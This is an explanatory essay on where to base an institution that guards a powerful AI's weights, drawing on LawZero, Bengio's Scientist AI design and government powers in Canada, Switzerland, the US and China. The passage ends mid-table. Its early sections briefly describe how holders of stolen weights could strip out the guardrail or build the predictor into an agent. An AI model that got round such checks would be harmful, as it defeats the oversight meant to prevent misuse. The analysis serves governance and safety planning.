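# Choosing a Host Country for an Institution That Guards a Powerful AI

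## What an AI custodian holds and how states can reach it

An AI custodian is an institution that holds a powerful AI system and decides who may use it and for what. Much like a high-security laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus, it works with the model and shares results with outsiders without giving them the model itself. Its most important holding is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

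Every such institution needs a seat, meaning the country under whose law it exists and where it has its headquarters. The choice matters because some governments could order the custodian to hand over its system or to turn away a rival's scientists. Others could stop it from buying chips or paying its staff, and any of them could try to steal a copy of the system. Proposals for a "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory modelled on the European physics centre near Geneva, involve the same choice on a larger scale. The states that matter most are the host states, where the custodian has offices, staff or machines, and the great powers, meaning the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries.

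### Why a system without goals needs a keeper

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, proposed with Cohen and other colleagues a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and put probabilities on statements about it, without acting in it. They foresaw using it to speed up science, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build still smarter systems safely.

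*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more formal version with three stages. First, software turns raw text into statements and marks most of them as claims. A post praising a drug enters the data as "this person wrote, on this date, that the drug works", not as the fact that it works. Next, a neural network called the predictor learns to estimate Q(y | x), the probability of a statement y in a context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by updating prior assumptions on the data. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after somebody uses an answer, which is the main reason Bengio and colleagues give for expecting it not to acquire goals.

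In the last stage, ordinary code around the predictor decides what to release. This code includes a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with staying silent. If the increase exceeds a threshold, which somebody has to choose, the system returns "no prediction". Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 if the system stays silent and 1 in 1,000 if it answers. On the logarithmic scale that Bengio and colleagues use, the increase is about 2.3, so the system would withhold the answer at a threshold of 2 and give it at a threshold of 3.

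The safety argument for this design covers only the danger that the predictor itself has hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse by people. This is a large omission because a predictor that can rank ten thousand molecules by how well they would treat a disease can presumably also rank them by how well they would poison, and being honest would not make it any less accurate at the second task. Weapons research, like drug research, consists largely of failed trials, which a good ranking would help researchers avoid.

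The guardrail may take care of this for people who send their questions through the official system. But it works in the code around the predictor, so a government or a gang with a copy of the weights could run the predictor without it or set the threshold wherever they liked. They could also build the predictor into an agent, a use that Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees do not rule out. Keeping the weights in one place and judging who is asking and why are jobs for an institution. This assumes that the weights are scarce. If an equally good predictor were free to download, a custodian would have little to guard except its records of who had asked what.

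### LawZero, the nearest real case

The institution closest to this description is LawZero, which Bengio launched in Montréal on June 3, 2025 to build the Scientist AI. It is a Canadian nonprofit corporation dating from May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). It developed within Mila, the Quebec AI institute, which Bengio founded. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) reported a team of over 15 researchers and said its nonprofit structure was meant to keep it "insulated from market and government pressures".

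LawZero's money came at first from philanthropy. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* put the total at US$30 million at launch and more than US$35 million after the Gates grant. LawZero (2025) announced that grant in August 2025 and named scientific research and drug discovery among the fields where the system would help. The question of who may put which queries to the system would also arise early in those fields.

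Canada and Germany then announced funding for LawZero on a different scale, "up to" C$300 million, on September 16, 2026 (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the plans include an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, through a partnership with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Germany pays half, about €100 million, which its digital ministry earmarked for research and development at the new German site, according to UNTERNEHMEN-HEUTE's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*.

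The article by Soltys also quotes Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, who said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". His remark is in tension with LawZero's claim, repeated in the same article, that it is insulated from government pressure. A minister's line at a funding announcement is weak evidence of any plan to direct the work, and Ottawa may want only research and jobs at home. Still, earlier statements suggest he meant it. In February 2026 the Government of Canada had named LawZero as a possible subject of joint work with Germany, in a release where Solomon called AI foundational to "economic strength and national security". The Logic had also reported Solomon's view that Canada needs its own infrastructure for such science.

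The nonprofit form removes shareholders, and with them the pressure to sell. It offers much less protection from governments, because a nonprofit corporation is created under a state's law and must obey that state's laws like any other company. LawZero has also set up a board and a Global Advisory Council to keep the organization to its mission, with the former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven as the council's first member. Members of these bodies can refuse a minister's request but cannot lawfully ignore a valid order.

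None of this has been tested, because LawZero is still building its system and does not yet guard a dangerous one. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and to use them first to check the actions of other AI systems. Parts of the design are unfinished. Bengio and colleagues describe what the software that sorts claims from facts must achieve, but leave the algorithm for later. LawZero would fully become a custodian if its predictor grew powerful enough that states wanted the weights for themselves.

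### An invented custodian and its holdings

Suppose that this has happened, some years from now, to an invented institution. Its headquarters and main machines are in Montréal, and it has a smaller office in Berlin. It employs 200 people of 30 nationalities, including Americans and Chinese. It runs its predictor on American-designed chips and keeps its only backup copy of the weights in the Berlin office. It is legally a Canadian nonprofit corporation. Both host governments give it grants, and it pays some of its suppliers in US dollars. It deliberately resembles LawZero, but nothing that happens to the invented custodian is a claim about the real organization.

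The model's weights are the custodian's most valuable holding and also the most portable. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief can copy the weights without removing the original, so the custodian may never notice, and no court can undo the copying.

Unlike the weights, the machines are bulky, use a lot of electricity, and are hard to steal but easy to shut down. A state that seizes them gets servers it could perhaps have bought, unless the weights are still on them. A state can also slowly end the service by blocking spare parts and software updates, though it acquires nothing by doing so.

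Query logs record who asked what. Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, describes the system he wants as "memoryless", so a log exists only if the institution decides to keep one. It has a strong reason to, because the system is easier to abuse without one. A user who spreads a weapons project over a hundred innocent-looking questions is visible only to somebody who can see all hundred. But intelligence services want the same log, because it shows which disease a health ministry fears, which material a company is about to patent and what a defence laboratory cannot work out for itself.

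Unpublished answers are a separate holding because some are more dangerous than anything the custodian releases. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the predictor has already produced a probability when the system returns "no prediction" in its place. If the custodian stores those probabilities, for example to check whether its guardrail works, it accumulates exactly the answers it judged too harmful to give. An answer can also come with a trace of the intermediate statements behind it, much like a proof sketch, so a stored answer may show how something could be done as well as whether it could.

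The custodian also holds its staff's knowledge of how they trained the predictor, which shortcuts failed, where the security is weak, and who has the passwords. No one can encrypt this knowledge or order it moved to another country. A few engineers who left together could take much of it with them, and a state that hired them might have less need for the weights.

Finally, a custodian's money includes both its bank balance and the grants it has yet to receive, which are easy to overlook. A commitment of "up to" a sum leaves open how much will arrive, and a government that has paid half can influence the custodian without issuing an order, because it could withhold the rest.

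### How a state gets a hold

The most obvious way for a state to reach a custodian is through territory. Its police and courts can reach anything or anyone inside its borders, such as a server hall, a filing cabinet, or an engineer on the way to work. For the invented custodian, this means Canada can reach the headquarters and Germany can reach the Berlin office, including the backup copy there.

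The state where a corporation is incorporated can also reach assets the corporation owns abroad, because that state can bind the directors who control them. A Canadian order to the board in Montréal might therefore reach a file in Berlin, though how far particular legal powers extend differs from country to country.

A state keeps some power over its citizens when they work in other countries. The home state of an American or Chinese engineer in Montréal can make laws that apply to its citizens abroad, refuse to renew the engineer's passport, or question the engineer on a visit home. It can also apply pressure through relatives who still live there. A custodian with 30 nationalities on its staff is exposed to this kind of pressure from 30 states, though they differ greatly in what they would be willing to do.

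A custodian's dependence on its suppliers is harder to escape than any other hold on it. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing from Nvidia, the American chip company, and said that access to such machines would be "essential" to training its system at scale. Buying from a local firm does not remove the dependence. Hypertec makes hardware in Canada, yet a separate project billed as "sovereign" AI combines that hardware with an Nvidia platform (Telecompaper, *Bell, Cohere, Hypertec, Buzz HPC partner to boost sovereign AI*). Germany has the same difficulty. Its government announced its own deal with Nvidia in October 2026, which *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) judged sensible but no replacement for sovereignty in hardware and software.

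Currency works in a similar way. Most payments in US dollars pass at some point through banks subject to American law, so the US government can have legal power over a payment from Montréal to a supplier in Asia even when neither party is American.

Any state with a capable intelligence service can try to gain covert access without any of these links, by breaking into the network, bribing an administrator or tampering with a part before delivery. Distance protects the custodian only a little against this, and good relations may not protect it at all, since states also spy on friendly governments.

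A state can also bypass the custodian by ordering a user in its territory to hand over the questions the user sent and the answers it received.

### Three dangers and the protections against them

These holds serve three different purposes, and a custodian that prepares for one may be helpless against the others. Compulsion is a legally binding order by a state to hand over, use, alter, withhold or keep secret something the custodian has. The state usually issues the order openly, although a secrecy order may forbid the custodian to tell anyone else.

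Sanctions are a state's ban on dealings with a named person or body. A sanctioned custodian keeps its weights and staff but can lose its bank account. Secondary sanctions punish foreigners who keep dealing with the target. An export control is a rule that goods, software or knowledge may not leave a country, or reach certain foreigners, without a licence. It can also harm a custodian, even one that nobody has a complaint against, by stopping a shipment of chips.

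Espionage is secret taking. The custodian gets no warning and no order it could contest, and it may believe for years that it has the only copies.

International bodies guard against the first of these dangers by signing a host agreement with the host state, which sets out the institution's legal status and protections. Two of these protections, immunity and inviolability, are easy to confuse. Immunity exempts the institution from the state's courts and legal process, so nobody can sue it there and no judge can order it to produce a document. Inviolability obliges the state not to enter, search or seize the institution's premises, archives or property, and to protect them from others. Police may not enter an embassy without consent, for example, and must also keep a mob out. A custodian needs both protections, because with immunity alone it could ignore a subpoena but officers could still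 remove its servers, and with inviolability alone it could keep officers out but a court could fine it each day for withholding files.

States give such protections mainly to treaty organizations, which several states create together by treaty, such as CERN. They sometimes give them to a recognized international body that no treaty created, such as the Red Cross committee in Geneva. LawZero is neither, and for now the invented custodian isn't either. Even if the custodian were, a host agreement would bind only the state that signed it. A promise from Canada puts no duty on the United States, and it doesn't help if a chip company stops responding to the custodian.

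Neutrality also has two senses. Host neutrality is a state's policy or legal duty of staying out of other states' wars. Institutional neutrality is the custodian's own practice of not favouring any state in access, staff, money or statements. A custodian can have either without the other. The invented custodian's hosts, Canada and Germany, both belong to NATO, so it lacks host neutrality, but it could still treat laboratories in Shanghai and Boston alike if its hosts let it. A custodian in a neutral country could serve only one bloc.

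### Who can reach what

The table shows the invented custodian's position before it has any host agreement. An entry means that the state has some power over the holding, not that the state would use that power or that its courts would approve.

| Holding | Canada | Germany | United States | China and other home states of staff | Any state, covertly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Territory and incorporation | Territory: the backup copy | American staff | Their nationals on the staff | Network break-in, or an insider with a drive |
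| Machines | Territory and incorporation | Territory: Berlin equipment only | Suppliers: chips, parts, software | Suppliers, where parts come from there | Sabotage, tampering before delivery |
| Query logs | Territory and incorporation | Territory: whatever Berlin stores | American staff; users on American soil | Their nationals; users on their soil | Interception of questions |
| Unpublished answers | Territory and incorporation | Territory: whatever Berlin stores | American staff | Their nationals on the staff | Network break-in, or an insider |
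| Staff knowledge | Territory: staff in Montréal | Territory: staff in Berlin | Nationality | Nationality | Recruitment, blackmail |
| Money | Territory, incorporation, Canadian grant | Territory, German grant | Currency: dollar payments | Little, unless it banks or raises money there | Monitoring of payments |

Canada and Germany have territorial power over the custodian in every row of the table, whether their governments are friendly or hostile. Canada's is stronger because the headquarters and main machines are in Montréal and the corporation is Canadian, while Germany's covers only what is in Berlin and the grant it pays. The custodian has no office or server in the United States. Washington can still restrict its machines and money, but its strongest powers would not give it the weights, so it could stop the custodian's work more easily than take it over. China has fewer open ways to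 reach the custodian than the other three, and would probably have to rely on its nationals or on spies to get the weights.

The backup copy protects the custodian against a fire in Montréal or the Canadian government locking it out of its building, but it also gives a second state's police a set of weights to seize. Moving the headquarters from Montréal to Geneva would put Switzerland in Canada's place in the table. The gain might be large or small, depending on what Switzerland would promise. The American column would hardly change, because the custodian would still use the same chips and dollars.

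## Testing a seat against government orders

A custodian can study government compulsion in advance, unlike theft, because the state's powers are in published laws that a lawyer can read before the institution signs a lease. For each power, the lawyer should establish who can issue an order, on what grounds, whether a court must approve it first, whether the state can keep it secret, and whether the order can demand use of the system as well as disclosure.

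Getting a court's approval beforehand matters more to a custodian than to most organizations. A company can recover a wrongly seized warehouse or its value in money, but a judge who rules after officials have copied the weights can't undo the copying. Secrecy makes this worse, since a custodian under a gag order can't warn its users or ask its other host government to object.

Most laws about data concern handing things over, so it is easy to overlook that a government could order the custodian to use the system. Suppose a defence ministry wants ten thousand compounds ranked as possible antidotes to a nerve agent. It could seize the weights, but it would also need the machines and the engineers. It would be simpler to order the custodian to run the ranking and deliver the list. The custodian would keep the weights but would have become a defence laboratory. An order to refuse every query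 from one country would change the institution just as much, and it too would require no handover.

An ordinary nonprofit, such as the hypothetical custodian in Montréal, has no immunity from government orders, so its safety depends on what its host country can legally demand.

### Canada

The Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) gives the cabinet its strongest powers. A disease outbreak can qualify as a "public welfare emergency", in which the cabinet may requisition and use property and direct people to provide essential services that they are competent to provide. A pandemic is probably the most likely occasion for using the Act on a custodian whose predictor is good at ranking drugs. The cabinet could take over the machines and direct the engineers to run them. In an "international emergency", which arises from coercion or serious force involving other countries, the cabinet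 may control a whole industry or service, including its equipment. In a war involving Canada or an ally, the cabinet may make almost any order that it reasonably believes is necessary or advisable.

No court has to approve any of this first, but the cabinet must have reasonable grounds for declaring an emergency, and the emergency must be one that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. Parliament votes on the declaration after it takes effect, and the declaration expires after 30 to 120 days, depending on the type of emergency, unless the cabinet renews it. The government must pay reasonable compensation for losses. In an international emergency, the cabinet may not use its powers to suppress the communication of information, which seems to rule out a gag order on the custodian. The part of the Act on war contains no such limit.

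Canada first used the Emergencies Act in February 2022, against truckers who were blockading Ottawa and several border crossings. The Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the government had lacked sufficient grounds. The ruling still mattered to people whose bank accounts the government had frozen, but it would have come nearly two years too late to protect a custodian whose model weights officials had copied.

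In ordinary times the relevant Canadian law is the *Defence Production Act* (1985), which mainly gives a minister the powers of a buyer. The minister can also demand regular reports from any business whose facilities could be adapted to produce defence supplies. The duties of contractors are a larger risk to a custodian. Anyone who enters into a defence contract must produce, on demand, records of any kind about the contract and about "his other business". If the custodian agreed to screen battery materials for the Canadian army, an official could ask for its logs of queries from a hospital that had nothing to do with the army. The Act also counts subcontracts and contracts with other NATO governments as defence contracts, so work for the German defence ministry might have the same effect.

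A pending bill, C-31, would widen this law by adding a category of "defence services" that includes "anything" required for national defence or national security, according to the law firm BLG (2026). A predictor's answers would fit that category more easily than the present list of arms, equipment, materials and things. The minister could still act on behalf of allied governments, as the present law allows with cabinet approval, so Canada could buy from the custodian to meet an American or German need. But the bill is still largely about buying, and a custodian can decline to sell. Competitive procurement would be the default, as Lagasse points out in *Analyzing the Defence Investment Agency Act*. Ottawa can also refuse an export permit for technology on its control list, which could stop a copy of the weights from being sent to Berlin.

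Canada's newest powers would come from Bill C-22, which covers "lawful access" by police and intelligence services to private communications and data. The government first proposed such rules in 2025 as part of a border bill, C-2. Ministers then moved the border measures into a separate bill and reworked the rest after consultations (Fasken, *The Government of Canada Introduces Bill C-22*, 2026). The House of Commons passed C-22 in June 2026. The law professor Michael Geist reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026) that the Senate passed it on December 3 by 58 votes to 6, with amendments that the House must now consider.

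The text that the House passed, published by the Parliament of Canada, applies to any "electronic service provider", meaning anyone who serves people in Canada or does business there and offers a service that stores, processes or transmits information electronically. A custodian that answers queries over the internet would qualify. The public safety minister could order it to build tools for extracting information, install equipment, or retain metadata (records of who connected and when, without the content) for up to six months. LawZero's Bengio wants a "memoryless" predictor, but an order to retain metadata could give it a partial memory.

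The minister would have to hear the custodian's objections and then get approval from the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official. The bill originally set no limit on how long an order could last. In *Additional observations from the Honourable Simon Noël K.C, Intelligence Commissioner*, the commissioner told a House committee that this raised a question about the effectiveness of oversight, and the House capped the orders at two years. The custodian could ask the Federal Court to review an order, but only after giving the minister 15 days' notice. Without the minister's permission, the custodian could not disclose the order's existence or contents, or that the minister had invited its comments. The Government of Canada justifies this confidentiality in its *Backgrounder* (2026) as a way to avoid tipping off the targets of investigations.

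These orders would only make sure that the custodian was able to supply information. Police would still need a warrant or another existing authority to obtain it. The bill also contains no power to make the custodian answer new questions for the state. However, a custodian should worry about the bill's inspection power. To check compliance, an inspector could, without a warrant, enter any place except a home and copy electronic data found there, including weights. Copying the weights would almost certainly exceed the purpose of the visit, and a court would probably agree, but again only after the copying had happened. Refusing to assist could cost the custodian up to C$250,000 a day.

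Some of this may still change. The most useful amendment for a custodian would require the cabinet and the minister to be satisfied that each obligation is "necessary and proportionate", which would give a court a standard to hold the minister to. *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that a Senate committee adopted the amendment by 10 votes to 2 over the objections of the bill's sponsor. The government opposed it. The full Senate voted 49 to 13 against a proposal that no order could force a provider to decrypt information or weaken encryption. The bill's existing exemption covers information that users have encrypted themselves, so it does not help a custodian that encrypts its own logs and holds the key.

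Another part of the bill lets police seek a court order requiring anyone who provides services to the public to identify who is behind an account. Geist (2026), in *Three Fixes for Lawful Access*, notes that police need to meet only the lowest threshold in Canadian criminal law to get the order, and that Justice officials agreed it could apply to a daycare. It could presumably also apply to a custodian.

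### Switzerland

Under the Intelligence Service Act, in force since 2017, Switzerland's intelligence service needs the approval of the Federal Administrative Court before it taps communications, enters a computer system or secretly searches premises. The defence minister must then clear the operation after consulting two cabinet colleagues. The permitted grounds include terrorism, espionage and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. If a custodian's predictor could help design a chemical weapon, one user's conduct might bring the custodian within the last of these grounds. In urgent cases the service may start at once and apply to the court within 24 hours, so it could copy two terabytes before applying.

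The Swiss government can use its emergency powers without going to court. The constitution allows the Federal Council, the seven-member cabinet, to issue ordinances and individual orders against serious threats to public order or security, for a limited time. In March 2023, the council used emergency powers over a few days to arrange the takeover of the failing bank Credit Suisse by its rival UBS, and it denied both banks' shareholders a vote on the merger. It could probably use the same powers to direct a research nonprofit to run its computers for the public good, although no Swiss government has tried.

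Swiss rules can also change without a vote in parliament. In January 2025 the Federal Council proposed a revised surveillance ordinance that would require online services with as few as 5,000 users to identify those users. Proton, an encrypted email company in Geneva, had built its business partly on the reputation of Swiss privacy law. In response to the proposal, it said in July 2025 that it would move most of its physical infrastructure out of Switzerland, starting with the servers for its AI assistant, Lumo. Proton remained a Swiss company, so its directors are still subject to Swiss courts.

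### The United States

American law gives the government an unusually direct way to demand use of an AI. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president make companies accept national defence orders and fill them before other work, without court approval. President Trump invoked it on March 18, 2020, according to Mondaq's *Canada Considers Emergency Procurement Measures to Respond to COVID-19*, and the government used it to compel manufacturers to produce medical supplies. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs and on how they protected their model weights. Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

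The Act's reach over AI systems is unsettled. It plainly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' for something a company already sells. It is much less clear that an official could use it to make a developer retrain a model or drop a condition of use. A similar demand arose in 2016, when a magistrate judge, relying on a different law, ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's phone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped its request after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on it.

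The AI company Anthropic faced such a demand in 2026. It had declined to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and in February the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* describes how the government then directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and moved to label the company a "supply-chain risk". Separately, officials judged the company's Mythos model too dangerous in the wrong hands and ordered Anthropic to block foreign users from it.

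A custodian with no federal contracts could survive the loss of federal customers, although a supply-chain label can also drive away private firms that work for the government. The order about Mythos is more worrying, because a single order like it could end an American custodian's claim to serve all nations. The custodian would keep its weights, staff and money but lose every scientist it served outside the country.

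American agencies can also make more routine demands for information without a judge's approval. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission must go to court to enforce such demands, so a company can argue its case before it complies. A genuine nonprofit is mostly outside the commission's authority but not the FBI's. The FBI's national security letters can require a communications provider to hand over basic customer records and keep the demand secret, though a judge will review the letter if the provider asks.

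### China

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep the secrets of that work. Intelligence agencies can ask for this help directly. The wording covers orders to disclose information, to use the AI and to keep silent, and anyone who obstructs intelligence work can be detained.

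Chinese officials reply that the law also requires agencies to respect people's rights, and that Beijing does not ask companies to spy abroad. Some foreign lawyers also think Western readers have made too much of a general clause, since many states expect help from their citizens. But the breadth of the duty matters less than whether a custodian could challenge a request it thought unlawful. In Montréal it could go to a judge who does not answer to the government, an option it would not have in Shanghai. The duty also applies to Chinese citizens generally, so Beijing could try to invoke it against a Chinese engineer working in Canada.

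Here are the main powers side by side.

| Power | Who orders | Main grounds | Court approval first? | Secret? | Can it demand use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Emergencies Act | Cabinet | National emergency | No; Parliament votes afterwards | Public declaration | Yes |
| Canada: Bill C-22 order (not yet law) | Public safety minister | Police and intelligence access | No; Intelligence Commissioner approves | Yes, by default | Only to extract and keep information |
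| Switzerland: emergency powers | Federal Council | Serious threat to order or security | No | Usually public | Probably |
| Switzerland: Intelligence Service Act | Intelligence service | Terrorism, espionage, weapons proliferation | Yes, except in urgent cases | Yes, usually with later notice | No |
| United States: Defense Production Act | President | National defence | No | Usually open | Yes, within unsettled limits |
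| China: National Intelligence Law | Intelligence agencies | National intelligence work | No | Yes | Yes |

In every row where a state can make the custodian work for it, it can do so without a court's prior approval. Judges approve searches because search law developed around private homes and papers, whereas powers over production developed around wars and shortages, when governments wanted factories to start work the same day. A predictor is something like both a store of papers and a factory, and the law protects it much better against searches than against orders to produce.

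### Orders that cross borders

Keeping data in another country may not protect a custodian from an order to hand it over. In 2013, an American judge approved a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad, and it won on appeal in 2016. But in March 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Control means roughly that the provider has the legal right or the practical ability to fetch the data. Under this test, an American warrant can cover a file in Dublin if the provider's engineer in Seattle can open it.

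The CLOUD Act did not give prosecutors new grounds for a search. They still need a warrant, based on probable cause, for the content of communications. The Act concerns data that providers hold for their customers, so it doesn't obviously cover weights on a custodian's own machines. It would matter if the custodian rented space from an American cloud company, even on a server in Montréal, because the weights would then be a customer's data. A custodian in Canada could realistically make this mistake, since three American firms take around 85% of the country's spending on cloud infrastructure, according to the bank RBC. Encryption helps with a stored backup if only the custodian has the key. It helps less on a rented machine that runs the model, because the machine normally has to decrypt the weights to use them.

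Canadian courts have made similar orders. In September 2025, in *The King v. OVH*, the Ontario Court of Justice upheld an order for data that the French cloud company OVH stored in France, Britain and Australia. The court held that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada and that its Canadian subsidiary had access to the data (Song and Graham 2026, *Bill C-22*). The case was under appeal in June 2026. If the reasoning survives, a Canadian court could order the invented custodian to hand over its backup in Berlin, because the Montréal headquarters can direct the Berlin office. A German court might likewise order the Berlin office to hand over anything its staff can access, even if it is stored in Canada.

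States also help enforce each other's orders. Bill C-22 would let Canada's justice minister receive a foreign order for subscriber information or transmission data (which show how a message was routed) and ask a Canadian court to enforce it. The custodian would at least get a local judge who could apply Canadian rights, which is better than having to choose between a foreign court's penalties and its host's.

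### SWIFT and the copy in Virginia

SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, had to make that choice. In 2001 it stored all its messages for 124 days at a centre in the Netherlands and kept a second copy in Virginia, so that a disaster at one site would not stop the world's payments. The invented custodian keeps a backup in Berlin for much the same reason.

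Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began serving subpoenas on SWIFT's centre in Virginia, which it could issue without a judge. SWIFT complied but bargained for limits: analysts could search the data only in connection with terrorism, an outside auditor checked their work, and SWIFT staff could watch the searches and stop them. Hardly any of the people whose payments were in the data knew about the programme until *The New York Times* and other newspapers revealed it in June 2006. That September, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian law in the way it handed over the data, which American law had required it to provide.

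SWIFT decided in 2007 to rebuild its network. From the start of 2010, messages between European banks stayed on servers in the Netherlands and Switzerland, where the United States could not obtain them with a subpoena in Virginia. It therefore had to negotiate with the European Union. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a second in July. The second agreement requires Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request before SWIFT supplies any data.

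American access continued after SWIFT moved the data, but a public treaty and a check by a European body replaced the secret order from one government. This improvement took more than eight years from the first subpoenas. SWIFT could wait that long because each payment message soon loses most of its value. The Treasury also needed new messages every month, which gave Europe bargaining power. By contrast, a state would need to obtain a custodian's weights only once.

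### UBS and the pressure on Switzerland

In the second case, the host state carried out a foreign demand. In 2008 American prosecutors were investigating UBS, then Switzerland's largest bank, for helping rich Americans hide money from the tax authorities. Swiss law made it a crime for bankers to reveal their clients' affairs, but it let the United States request files from the Swiss tax administration. Clients could appeal to a Swiss court before any file left the country, and some had already done so.

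American prosecutors threatened to indict UBS. An indictment might have destroyed the bank, whose balance sheet was several times the size of the Swiss economy. On February 18, 2009, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered the immediate handover of files on fewer than 300 clients. UBS agreed the same day to pay $780 million, and the prosecutors deferred the charges. Two days later the Federal Administrative Court told FINMA to hold the files back, but the Americans already had them.

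By then the United States had gone to court for about 52,000 more accounts. The two governments settled in August 2009 on roughly 4,450. After a Swiss court found in January 2010 that this settlement lacked a sufficient legal basis, the Swiss parliament supplied one by approving the settlement as a treaty. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in January 2010 that the original handover had been unlawful, but the Federal Supreme Court reversed that ruling in July 2011. The Supreme Court found that the banking law had not given FINMA the power it claimed, but that the authorities could rely on their general power to avert a grave danger.

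Swiss judges took the clients' rights seriously throughout, but this did not help the UBS clients whose files had left in February 2009. In addition to applying its legal test, a custodian should therefore measure the shortest time in which a copy could lawfully leave its custody after a demand arrives, which was less than a day for those clients' files.

### Whether a small state is safer

There are two good arguments for choosing a small state under the rule of law. Such a state has fewer military uses for a powerful predictor than the United States or China, so it is less likely to want one for itself. Its officials also have to act through rules that a court can examine. *Just Security* describes Canada as rule-bound, whereas it finds that the United States government controls AI through discretionary measures that companies can contest only after the fact.

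The contrast is probably right about the United States, but the evidence about Canada is weaker than it looks. It comes largely from a directive on how federal departments may use automated decisions, which does not cover what the Canadian government may demand from a laboratory. Bill C-22 provides better evidence, but that evidence is mixed. The bill includes published criteria, an independent approver and a right to go to court, which an American directive may lack. It also makes secrecy the default, so a government can follow every rule in the bill without the public ever learning of the order.

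The UBS case points to a different weakness. A small state may be less likely to initiate an order itself but more likely to pass on another state's, because a larger state can threaten something it values more than the custodian. The United States already presses the two obvious hosts, Canada and Switzerland, on other matters. In March 2026 the American trade representative listed Canada's plan for sovereign computing as a trade barrier, as RBC notes. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on many Swiss goods, which it agreed to lower that November. Neither measure was a demand for data, but both suggest how the United States might respond if a host refused one.

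UBS is an imperfect comparison, because Switzerland gave way to save a bank whose failure would have hurt millions of its own people. No custodian would be that important to its host's economy, so an American threat against the custodian alone would put less pressure on the Swiss government. But Switzerland would also lose less by giving the custodian up. If the United States threatened Swiss exports instead, a few ministers might have to weigh an entire industry against a nonprofit with 200 employees, and it is hard to be confident that they would choose the nonprofit.

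A small state is therefore a safer host when the orders come from the host's own government. Its advantage is large compared with China, and smaller but real compared with the United States. It can at most delay orders that come from a great power. The length of the delay depends on whether a judge must rule before anything irreversible happens, which varies more between laws than between countries. In Switzerland, for example, an intelligence officer normally needs a court's permission to search the custodian, but the cabinet could take control of it in an emergency without a court's permission.

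### When a custodian ought to obey

Many government orders, however, would not be dangerous. If a user were designing a nerve agent, the police should be able to get a warrant for the logs. If the custodian's managers were selling access to friends or hiding a failure of the guardrail, somebody outside the institution should be able to make them stop. An institution that no government can compel answers only to its own unelected board.

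Compelled use can be legitimate too. When a pandemic begins, a custodian might already have promised its machines for the next six months to materials scientists who had booked them fairly. An elected government that publicly moved vaccine research to the front of the queue for a fixed period would be doing its job. It might not need an order. Global News' *Coronavirus outbreak* reported that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said during the COVID-19 pandemic that he had no need to compel manufacturers as Trump was doing, because Canadian companies were "putting their hands up". Companies are probably more willing to volunteer when the government has the power to compel them.

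The difficulty is that people outside the host country also have a stake in how the custodian is used. If a Canadian cabinet misuses it and a hospital in Nairobi loses its place in the queue, the hospital's patients, unlike Canadians, cannot vote that cabinet out. Even a fully democratic order may look to the rest of the world like one country taking a shared resource for itself. This objection is strongest against orders to serve the host's army or to shut out a rival country's scientists. It is weakest against a warrant for the questions one suspect asked the AI, because most countries would want their own police to be able to get such a warrant.

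A custodian that could refuse every government order could block good orders as well as bad ones. It would do better to look for a seat where an official can obtain one user's records through a judge within days, but cannot obtain the AI's weights without a hearing that the custodian is allowed to attend. None of the four countries guarantees an ordinary nonprofit such a hearing in an emergency.

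## Choosing a legal form that limits those orders

An ordinary nonprofit has to obey all of these laws, but some other institutions in the same country may not have to. Swiss police need permission to enter CERN or the headquarters of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and in most cases a Swiss judge cannot make either of them hand over a file. The protection a custodian could get depends mainly on its legal form. Apart from regional forms such as the European Union's joint undertakings, it could remain an ordinary nonprofit, become a recognized international body, or persuade several states to found it by treaty.

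| | Ordinary nonprofit | Recognized international body | Treaty organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Register under national law | Found a nonprofit, win recognition from other states, negotiate with the host | States sign and ratify a treaty, then the organization negotiates with the host |
| Likely time | Weeks | Three years to many decades | Three years or more |
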